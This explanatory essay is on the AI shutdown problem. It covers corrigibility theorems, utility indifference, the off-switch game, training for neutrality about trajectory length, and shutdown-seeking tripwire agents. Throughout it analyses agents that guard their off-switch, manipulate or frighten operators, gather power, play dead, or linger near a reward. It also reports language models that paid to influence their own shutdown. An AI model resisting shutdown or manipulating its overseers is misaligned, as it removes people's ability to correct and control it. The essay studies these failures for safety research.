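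The main difference between a planning agent and a bacterium that kills itself when infected is that the agent compares outcomes, so it could call off its sacrifice if there were nobody left to save. Chen, Akusobi and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental T4-Family Bacteriophages Evolve to Escape Abortive Infection via Multiple Routes*, describe a bacterium that carries a toxin together with an RNA molecule that holds it in check. Infection by certain phages separates the two and releases the toxin, which first stops the cell growing and eventually kills it. Phages can evolve ways to avoid setting off the toxin. *Phage "delay" towards enhancing bacterial escape from biofilms* points out that natural selection wouldn't favour a fatal defence in a bacterium that lives alone.

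Relatedness also matters less to a planning agent than it does in Hamilton's rule. A good successor needs to pursue the same goal, which a machine with a completely different design may do and a close copy with one altered line in its objective may not. Natural selection can spread a self-destructive gene only if other carriers survive to reproduce. The last paperclip maximiser, however, could turn itself into clips and leave no survivors, because its goal requires only that the clips exist.

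## Why is it hard to make an agent indifferent to being switched off?

An agent is indifferent to being switched off only if stopping and continuing score exactly the same under its objective, and almost any change in its circumstances makes one score higher than the other. Even a slight difference gives the agent a reason to protect itself if continuing scores higher, or to press its own off switch if stopping does.

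Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad summarises their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and stays open to correction as it develops. An agent that can do more for its goal by staying on has no obvious reason to do any of this.

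### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

One approach is to give the agent two goals. It pursues a normal goal, such as discovering facts, until someone presses the button. After that it pursues a shutdown goal, which it meets by switching itself off. But the agent can foresee the change, so it will steer towards whichever goal it expects to score higher on.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. If the agent leaves the button alone, its operators will press it with probability 0.5. Guarding the button lowers that to 0.1, and interfering to get it pressed raises it to 0.9. Guarding is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. The designer can try to even things out by adding a bonus for shutting down:

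| Bonus | Value of shutdown | Guard the button | Leave it alone | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9.4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |

When continuing is worth 10, the agent is indifferent only if the bonus is exactly 6. With that bonus, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed if a new opportunity raises the value of continuing to 15, and will try to get it pressed if a setback lowers that value to 7.

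The bonus therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that does this, so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed (Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). The method is known as utility indifference.

Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail to be shutdownable. Suppose the correction gives every action the value it would have if nobody pressed the button. The agent then plans as if nobody ever will. If the button's wiring contains a part worth 0.01 to the normal goal, the agent will take it, because breaking the button doesn't lower the value of its plan. It also has no reason to repair a broken button. It might even start dismantling a bridge support at 11:55 when it knows that its operators intend to switch it off at noon.

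### Three theorems about the button

Thornley's first theorem shows that the problem doesn't depend on particular numbers. It covers situations where the agent can guard the button, leave it alone or try to get it pressed, and where this choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available |
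| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to affect the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes it values equally makes no difference to it |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
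| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B |

Under these assumptions, an agent with even a tiny preference about the button will always act on it, either guarding the button or trying to get it pressed. In the example, guarding raises the agent's expected value by 0.4 times the difference between the value of continuing and the value of stopping. If continuing is worth 10 and stopping 9.99, guarding adds only 0.004, but the agent will still do it if guarding has no downside. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that wrongly believes it can protect the button will try to.

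Armstrong's correction avoids the theorem by violating one of its assumptions, Option Set Independence. The agent values the same shutdown at 10 when continuing is worth 10, and at 15 when continuing is worth 15. Thornley finds this approach somewhat promising but thinks most of the other assumptions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead.

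The first theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about the button. The second theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to lack such a preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and complete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

Suppose an agent can have a short life or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it values a short life with three facts exactly as much as a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

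Interfering with the button usually takes time and energy, which might deter the agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that this deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient. The theorem keeps the second theorem's assumptions and adds two more. The first is that the agent is indifferent between two lives if they achieve the same amount at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both. The second is that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now for enough more later. Such an agent will sometimes give up part of its goal now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and it will give up more the more patient it is.

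Thornley's example is an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If the agent is indifferent to adding a step in which it discovers nothing before shutdown, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. An agent with a discount factor of γ would give up as many as 101γ facts, which is about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.1. The agent with γ = 0.1 is more impatient and so easier to shut down, but it would also choose 10 facts now over 90 at the next step. Thornley considers impatience promising, though any degree of it makes the agent either less useful or harder to shut down than we would like.

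### Training an aversion to the button

The designer could instead penalise the agent for touching the button. In the example, guarding adds 2.4 when continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 4, so a penalty of 5 is enough to deter the agent. If the agent later finds an opportunity worth 100, guarding adds 0.4 × 96 = 38.4, and the penalty no longer deters it. The designer faces the same problem as when setting a failure penalty, but may also not know how good the agent's opportunities will become.

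Thornley also doubts that a learned aversion would cover every form of interference. An agent trained not to block a person's path to the button could still hide its behaviour, talk the person out of pressing it, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Designers can train against each trick they think of, but they can't yet tell whether the agent has learned a general rule against interference or only to avoid those particular tricks. According to the third theorem, a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot to find a trick it hasn't learned to avoid.

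### Letting a human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers an agent that is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an agent's plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to the human, and only the human knows which. Carrying it out is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human will allow the plan when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −12, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. If it couldn't consult the human, its best option would be to switch itself off.

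If the human always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good for the agent as carrying out the plan or switching itself off, whatever the plan might be worth. But if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 11e, and the agent does better to switch itself off when e is above about 45%. An agent that is confident in its plan tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it thinks the plan has a 95% chance of being worth 10, carrying it out is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, so the agent will overrule a human who is wrong more than about 6% of the time.

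*Off-switching not guaranteed* (Neth 2025) objects that an agent might not value learning what the human thinks, and might not be certain of learning what the human really prefers. An agent that maximises expected value never expects free information to leave it worse off, but agents that follow some other decision rules may prefer not to have it. The second objection applies even to an expected-value maximiser, as the case of the fallible human shows.

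Later work studied a partially observable version of the game, where the agent can know things the human doesn't. Suppose the agent has checked the plan and knows it is worth 10, while the human knows only that such plans are worth −1 on average. A sensible human would stop the plan, so the agent gets 0 by waiting for the human's decision and 10 by going ahead. The agent therefore bypasses the human, even though they want the same thing and neither has made a mistake. It would have a reason to wait if it could show the human its evidence first.

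### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad raises a related objection, that Thornley's first theorem leaves out whether anyone has asked the agent to shut down. On a walk, Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

A request can change what the agent believes. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −90 if it leads to a disaster, while stopping is worth 4. Continuing is better as long as the agent thinks a disaster is less than 6% likely. If a request raises its estimate from 1% to 20%, the expected value of continuing falls from 9 to −10. The first theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will help its operators press the button.

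A request can also matter to the agent for its own sake. An agent that respects people's wishes might guard its button against a passing child but not against an operator who has just asked it to stop. It cares how the button was pressed, so it doesn't satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The first version of this reply works only if the agent trusts the request and counts the disaster as a loss. If operators often raise false alarms, a request might raise the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to only 3%. Continuing would then be worth 7, and the agent would still guard the button. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to stop to prevent a disaster that left its paperclips unharmed. The second version works only if the agent cares more about people's wishes than about what it would gain by continuing.

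Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people could resist being switched off. But he argues that expecting agents to care so little that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning requires a strong and so far undefended assumption. He compares such agents to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. Thornley worries that designers can't yet check how general or how strong an agent's learned concerns are. The dispute therefore depends on what training produces, which neither the theorem nor the reply can establish.

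### No preference between short and long lives

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a design meant to work even for an agent that wants only paperclips. The agent's preferences would be incomplete, as people's often are. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, the chips would have made them prefer the mint.

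Thornley wants agents to have preferences between many pairs of lives that end at the same time, but none between lives that end at different times. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. No improvement to the longer of two lives would therefore make the agent always choose it.

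Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Suppose a short life is worth 4 and a long one 10, and guarding the button lowers either value by 1 but cuts the chance of a short life from 0.5 to 0.1. An ordinary agent guards the button, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 is more than the 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 from leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares lives of the same length, and guarding makes a life of either length worse, so the agent leaves the button alone.

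If there were no penalty for guarding the button, the agent would have no reason to avoid guarding it and might do so by chance. Any penalty is enough to prevent this, provided it applies whether the agent runs for a short or a long time. A penalty of 0.01 for touching the button would be enough, whereas deterring an ordinary agent takes a penalty larger than everything it could gain by guarding the button.

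Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. Without a plan, the ice-cream buyer could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but a designer only needs to know that the agent can do it.

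### Training agents to choose at random

Training normally rewards an agent for finding the best action and repeating it. To make an agent choose at random between trajectory lengths, Thornley and others lower its reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. They call this method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

A simplified version shows why choosing at random earns more reward. Suppose a perfect run earns 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length. Over four runs, an agent that always chooses a long run earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. Two long runs and two short ones would earn 3.8, but an agent without memory can't keep track of which lengths it has already chosen. If it chooses each length with probability 0.5, it earns about 3.71 on average.

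Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first used this method on simple agents that moved around small grids. They measured how useful and how neutral the agents were. Usefulness is the reward an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a life of the same length. Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths of life, and with two lengths it runs from 0 to 1. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

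In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (April 2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the work to agents with neural networks and to a language model. The agents were still useful and neutral in situations they hadn't met in training. The grid agents collect coins and can step on a button that gives them more time. When trained with the standard learning algorithms PPO and A2C, their Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher, respectively, than that of agents trained in the ordinary way. The language model reached the maximum score for Usefulness and came close to the maximum for Neutrality.

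Choosing evenly between lengths when both are on offer is only part of what Thornley needs. The agent must also refuse to pay for a change in when it stops. By July 2026, Cullen and colleagues had tested this with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a setting unlike their training, where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

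| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Training would have almost solved the problem if the models always took their most likely option, but language models often pick among their options at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If a model has a 0.30 chance of giving something up to influence its shutdown on each of five independent occasions, it will do so at least once 83% of the time. Under Thornley's theory, both probabilities should be 0, so the training moved the models in the right direction but did not yet produce the agent he describes.

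### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse because they don't try to live longer when a longer life would let them do more good. He compares them to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button for extra time and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both get a perfect Usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. The gains of 11% and 18% therefore don't answer Thorstad's objection.

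Thorstad adds that the loss can be as large as we like if the longer run offers enough coins. This is true of the number of coins lost, but with two equally likely run lengths, the loss can't exceed half of what an ordinary agent collects. With ten lengths, only one of which offers a worthwhile number of coins, it could approach 90%.

How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If its operators keep it on while it is useful, it loses little by not extending its own life. But a probe on a distant planet has to look after itself. If a flat battery counts as the end of its life, a neutral probe won't give up an hour of work to recharge. The designer could instead count a flat battery as a pause, so that only a shutdown command ends the probe's life. Over any long life, a charged probe would then achieve more than a flat one, which could make recharging worth the lost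 hour, and the probe would still have no reason to resist the command.

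## What would an agent do if being shut down were its goal?

An agent whose final goal was to be shut down would take whichever route to shutdown looked best. If it could reach its off-switch, it would switch itself off. If it couldn't, it might do useful work for people who had promised to press the switch. Several researchers have suggested building advanced AI this way, so that a system too powerful to control would shut itself down. But the agent may find other routes, such as frightening people into pressing the switch.

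### From tripwire to payment

LessWrong's *Tripwire* defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. Designers normally have to specify those signs in advance. In 2016, Martin and colleagues doubted that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent, and suggested using the agent's own objective as the tripwire instead. An agent whose rewards are all negative would destroy itself once it became competent enough, rather than go on improving itself. They called this proposal tentative. They also warned that an agent that wants to destroy itself is a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so would be a significant design challenge.

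Later versions added a way to get work out of the agent. In *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023), Eric Zhang proposed an agent whose main goal is to stop and whose second goal is to do its operators' task. The name comes from cartoon creatures that exist to complete one task and then vanish. The agent can also stop by solving a problem that is too hard for it at first but that it should be able to solve long before it becomes dangerous.

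In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. Operators block its access to the shutdown switch until it has done what they ask. They might, for example, lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The agent then works to get access, but if it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment", because people benefit from what the agent does to reach a goal they don't share.

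### When the agent works and when it stops

Suppose being off is worth 1 to the agent, running is worth nothing, and γ is 0.99. A job of 50 steps, after which the operators are certain to switch it off, is worth 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61. At each step the agent can instead try to reach the switch, and succeeds with probability s. Trying until it succeeds is worth

0.99s / (0.01 + 0.99s)

The agent gives up the job when this is the higher value:

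| Length of the job | Value of doing it | Chance per attempt above which the agent gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 9.6% |
| 50 steps | 0.61 | 1.5% |
| 200 steps | 0.13 | 0.16% |

A longer job therefore makes the tripwire more sensitive and the agent less useful. An employer can keep a worker on a long job by paying in instalments, but operators can't give an agent part of a final shutdown for finishing part of a job.

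The agent's impatience matters because, without discounting, even a very weak agent would be certain to reach the switch eventually if each attempt had any chance of success, so trying to reach it would be as good as working.

Conitzer worries that an agent might spend all its time looking for a way to shut down, but expects that designers can ensure that giving up soon becomes the better choice. Suppose an agent with a 50-step job thinks there is a 10% chance that it can reach the switch, and that if it can, each attempt works half the time. After one failure it lowers that 10% to 5.3%, and after two to 2.7%. A third attempt would have only a 1.4% chance of working, which is below the threshold in the table, so the agent starts the job. This supports Conitzer's reply, provided the agent draws the right conclusion from its failures.

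### A second goal or a promise

In Conitzer's two versions, described in the opening section, the agent either has useful work as a second goal or does it in return for a promised shutdown. The promise motivates the agent only as far as the agent trusts it, and once a job is done, the operators have a reason to ask for another before shutting the agent down. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep their word, the 50-step job is worth 0.30, and the agent gives it up once an attempt has more than a 0.4% chance of success. An agent with a second goal doesn't need to trust the operators, because it values the work itself.

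That leaves the designer to decide how much more shutdown should count than work. Suppose work is worth 2 a day to the agent and γ is 0.99 per day, so working forever is worth 200. If shutdown is worth 150, an agent that can reach its switch will keep working, and the tripwire fails. If shutdown is worth 300, it will switch itself off, but a weaker agent will then give up a day's work to attempt shutdown whenever the attempt has more than a 2% chance of success. If shutdown is worth 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.25%. If shutdown has absolute priority, the agent never works while it can do anything to make shutdown more likely.

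Conitzer also warns that a language model given a second goal besides shutdown may put off shutting down until it has achieved that goal as fully as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. This could happen if earlier training has taught the model to complete every objective it receives.

The promise of shutdown may also look like a threat to the agent. One reader of Zhang's post argued that an agent that wants to be off would rather never have been built. If its makers build only agents they expect to cooperate, they would never build one disposed to refuse, which gives the agent a reason to refuse. Zhang replied that his agent also wants to do the task for its own sake, and that designers might be able to make it value having been created. The objection applies only to agents that choose as if their decision could influence what their makers predicted. An agent that considers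 only the future consequences of its choice would gain nothing by refusing, since it already exists.

### Getting someone else to press the switch

Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) gives an ordering of difficulty that would make the bargain work: the agent's job should be easiest, then switching itself off, then killing its operators. The ordering leaves out persuading or frightening an operator into pressing the switch, which may be easier than all three. If an alarming act had a 0.9 probability of leading the operators to switch the agent off five steps later, it would be worth 0.86 to the agent, compared with 0.61 for doing the 50-step job.

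This was the main reason Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015 for preferring an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson divide the objection into two. The agent might harm people by manipulating them, or people might switch it off so often that they get no work from it. They reply that designers can correct the set-up after each failure, because an agent that fails this way ends up switched off. For example, if an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself shut down, the designers can make the next version gain less by doing so.

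One of their suggestions is a slow shutdown, in which the operators quickly reduce the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, but leave it barely running for some time. In the example above, a slow shutdown lasting 100 steps would lower the value of the alarming act to 0.31, so the agent would do its job instead. However, the slow shutdown must last almost as long as the job to deter the agent. If the job took 200 steps, doing it would be worth only 0.13, and the slow shutdown would have to last about 185 steps.

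Their reply works if the agent's first alarming act involves disturbing pictures, but not if it is a disaster. A shutdown-seeking agent also has less reason than most agents to avoid causing a disaster. An agent that wants to make staples risks being switched off if it threatens people, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent wants that response. Its operators could remove its reason to carry out any credible threat by shutting it down immediately, but then they would get no work from it.

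Conitzer replies that any ability dangerous enough to worry people should give the agent an easier way to shut down. An agent that can manipulate people could then shut down by getting someone to visit a particular web page, so it would not need to frighten anyone. This is better than correcting mistakes afterwards because it removes the incentive before the agent does harm. It works only for abilities the designers foresee, and Conitzer accepts that they may misjudge some.

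### Making sure of the end

An agent that wants to be off may first gather power, so that nobody can stop it or switch it on again. Goldstein and Robinson think it has less reason to do this than an agent with an ordinary goal. The machine with 32 paperclips keeps recounting them because it is still running and can never be certain that it has finished. An agent whose goal is to shut down can't keep checking once it has succeeded, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since anything that is thinking can tell that it is still running.

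This rules out precautions after shutdown but not before it. Goldstein and Robinson add that a reasonable attempt to shut down straight away is more reliable than first trying to disempower people, who may notice and stop the agent from ever shutting down.

Suppose an immediate attempt has a 95% chance of switching the agent off for good, with a 5% chance that someone restarts it. Spending 100 steps gathering power would raise the 95% to 99%, but people might catch the agent first and keep it running:

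| Chance of being caught | Discount factor | Value of gathering power first | Value of stopping now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Goldstein and Robinson's reply therefore holds for an agent that is impatient or that people would probably catch. It fails for a patient agent that is good at avoiding detection, which is the kind we most need the tripwire to stop.

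What the agent does beforehand also depends on exactly what it wants:

| Goal | What the agent has reason to do first |
|---|---|
| To be switched off once | Reach the switch |
| To be switched off as often as possible | Arrange for someone to keep restarting it |
| To sleep without interruption | Protect itself while it is off |
| Never to run again | Prevent anyone from restarting it |
| For no copy of itself to run | Destroy the copies too |

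Slime Mold Time Mold considers sleep a more dangerous goal than death, because an agent that wanted undisturbed sleep might kill everyone who could wake it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an agent has less reason to protect itself if its goal is permanent shutdown. But an agent that wants never to run again has a reason to disempower anyone who could restart it. Of the goals in the table, only being switched off once gives the agent no interest in what happens afterwards, and training meant to produce that goal might accidentally produce one of the others. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent might learn to maximise its number of shutdowns, or might regard every similar system as itself and try to destroy the whole world.

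### Helpers and delays

The agent might also build other agents, either to do its job for it or to make sure it is shut down. Readers of Zhang's post imagined the agent creating another that would destroy it and then go on to do something else. Goldstein and Robinson reply, much as Salib argues about successors, that the agent would have its own reasons to want a safe helper, so it might well give the helper the goal of shutting down too.

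This reply is weak because the agent only needs the helper to behave until the agent is off. If the helper's job is to prevent a restart, the agent even has a reason to build one that keeps running.

Delay is also harmful, since the agent may use the time to rearrange the world in favour of its plan. Conitzer would have the objective require the agent to stop quickly and with little effect on the world, and would make the switch fast and reliable so that the agent needs little preparation. Discounting gives the agent a reason to be quick. If preparing for a year would raise its chance of success from 95% to 99%, it will wait unless a year's delay reduces the value of shutdown by more than about 4%. Requiring little effect on the world is harder to express, because designers would have to say which effects count.

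A late success could also be harmful. Conitzer imagines an agent that works for years without reaching its switch, so people come to depend on it, and then one day shuts itself down. They might go back to an earlier version, but if a published discovery had helped the agent, the earlier version might now be able to shut itself down too. Conitzer therefore prefers switches that an agent will work out either at once or never. This reduces the risk, but designers would find it hard to know that an agent will never solve a problem.

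Some agents might delay shutting down to help others shut down. Under certain theories of rational choice, an agent can treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide. If it helps them shut down, it has more reason to expect that they will help it. Conitzer suggests making the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs". An agent with that goal gains nothing from being helped, so it no longer has this reason to help others. The added condition deals with this case, but it complicates a goal whose main attraction was its simplicity.

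Goldstein and Robinson fully concede one instrumental goal, which is for the agent to keep the goal it has. The agent may resist if people try to replace that goal with a different one, because losing it would make the agent less likely to shut down.

### An agent that stays beside the switch

A designer might reward an agent for taking steps towards shutdown, and so give it a reason never to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how this can happen unintentionally. When people choose between two clips of an agent's behaviour, they often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A program that learns rewards from these choices may then treat a promising position as valuable for its own sake.

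They study an example with three states. The agent begins in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. If it succeeds, it reaches a middle state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the middle state is 5 instead of −1. Full rounds then earn 1.03 per step by the learned reward and staying in the middle earns 5, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible. Any learned reward above 0.99 for the middle state would have the same effect, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of true reward and expected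 future reward leads to this outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough.

They extend the point to shutdown with an informal argument. An agent whose goal is shutdown can collect the reward for approaching shutdown again and again, but once it shuts down, it cannot go back for more.

A small case shows how little reward it takes. Suppose an agent is standing beside its off-switch. Pressing the switch gives 100, once, and waiting gives r for each step. Waiting for ever is worth r/(1 − γ), so the agent never presses the switch if r is above 100(1 − γ):

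| Discount factor | Reward per step that keeps the agent running |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 10 |
| 0.99 | above 1 |
| 0.999 | above 0.1 |

At γ = 0.99 and r = 2, waiting is worth 200, compared with 100 for shutting down, so an agent trained to seek shutdown stays on, as one that seeks survival would. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited run would stay on for any r above 0, because a single reward of 100 adds nothing to that average. Giving future rewards more weight makes the problem worse here, as it did when the agent could gather power first.

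A designer who adds the reward for approaching by hand can use the 1999 theorem on changing rewards safely to discourage the agent from lingering at the switch. Let Φ be 50 beside the switch and 0 everywhere else, including when the agent is off. At γ = 0.99, walking up to the switch adds 49.5, each step of waiting there subtracts 0.5, and pressing it gives 100 − 50 = 50. A reward learned from people's choices contains no such correction unless the learning method separates what people want from how they expect to get it.

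Marklund and colleagues cite a case from a 2018 study of agents playing Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward, instead of completing the level, which would have ended the game. This is good evidence that the mechanism can affect trained agents, though this agent's intended goal was to get the key, not to end its own run.

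### Stopping too soon, or not at all

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) say that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of doing its tasks. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable agent with this goal might shut itself down immediately. They see this as a warning that its makers can't yet control an agent that capable, and think people should be relieved that it had no other goal.

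The lost work still gives developers a reason to build something else. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and then building agents with ordinary goals for everyday use. They acknowledge that the everyday agents would then have no tripwire. It is also unclear how much developers would learn from the tests, since a process that reliably produces agents with the goal of being shut down may not be as reliable at producing agents with more complicated goals.

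Selection also works against the proposal. Suppose developers train 1,000 systems that can all switch themselves off, but ten fail to acquire the goal of doing so. The other 990 shut down, leaving only the ten that the tripwire can't catch. If the developers copy the systems that keep working, the next generation will descend from those ten.

In an informal theorem, Conitzer states the conditions under which the tripwire would work. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which an agent can reach its off switch. Developers must test an agent between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That agent must shut itself down at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger agents. If all these conditions hold, nobody creates a dangerous agent.

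If ability could be measured on a single scale, with the switch within reach at 50 and danger starting at 80, an agent at 60 would give the warning, but there would be no warning if ability jumped from 45 to 85. Real agents have many abilities, and an agent might become dangerously persuasive while remaining poor at everything that would help it reach the switch. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses the theorem to show how much could go wrong. The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the proposal depends on whether developers can make them true.

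### Can anyone give an agent exactly this goal?

Supporters argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining it as computing use below some threshold, and training the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They point out that the agent may learn to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the power supply so that it could keep pressing the button. Setting all the agent's rewards below 0, as Martin and colleagues did, might avoid this by tying the goal to rewards stopping.

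Gunter and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal agent that stops in one environment will also stop in a similar one, with an expected delay of at most about one extra step. The proof excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. For example, an agent might get −1 per step while running and 0 when off. If a new computer has a standby mode with a reward of 0.001 per step, the agent will choose standby and never switch off, even though the new computer differs only slightly from the old one.

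Slime Mold Time Mold proposes testing whether an agent has the right goal by giving it the chance to shut itself down and seeing whether it does. This test is harder to fake than most, because an agent that only pretends to want shutdown still has to shut down to pass. But an agent that expects its operators to restart it loses little by pretending. An agent that isn't pretending may also have learned only to press the button used in training.

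One critic of Zhang's proposal argued that if designers could instil a wish to stop that didn't lead to copies, side effects or elaborate plans, they could use the same tools to make an agent want something useful. Zhang replies that stopping at once is an unusually easy limited goal. That may be true if the agent only has to stop, but it is harder to specify an agent that also has to work, trust its operators and leave other people alone. Zhang also notes that an agent with experiences might suffer from wanting not to exist, and one reader thought this was enough reason for a strong bias against building it.

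It might be enough for an agent to want to be shut down only when continuing would do harm. Thorstad doesn't assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. Gunter and colleagues describe a stricter definition of good behaviour by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, under which an agent must ensure that it receives a shutdown command whenever continuing would be expected to do harm. Such an agent could work normally the rest of the time, but it would need to recognise harm, which the simpler goal of being shut down was supposed to make unnecessary.

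No published experiment appears to have given an agent shutdown as its final goal and then offered to switch it off in return for work. Goldstein and Robinson support their proposal with arguments alone, as does Conitzer. The closest results are accidental. Kobayashi's robot, for example, learned to hurry to its safety cut-off, but nobody offered to stop it sooner in return for doing something useful.
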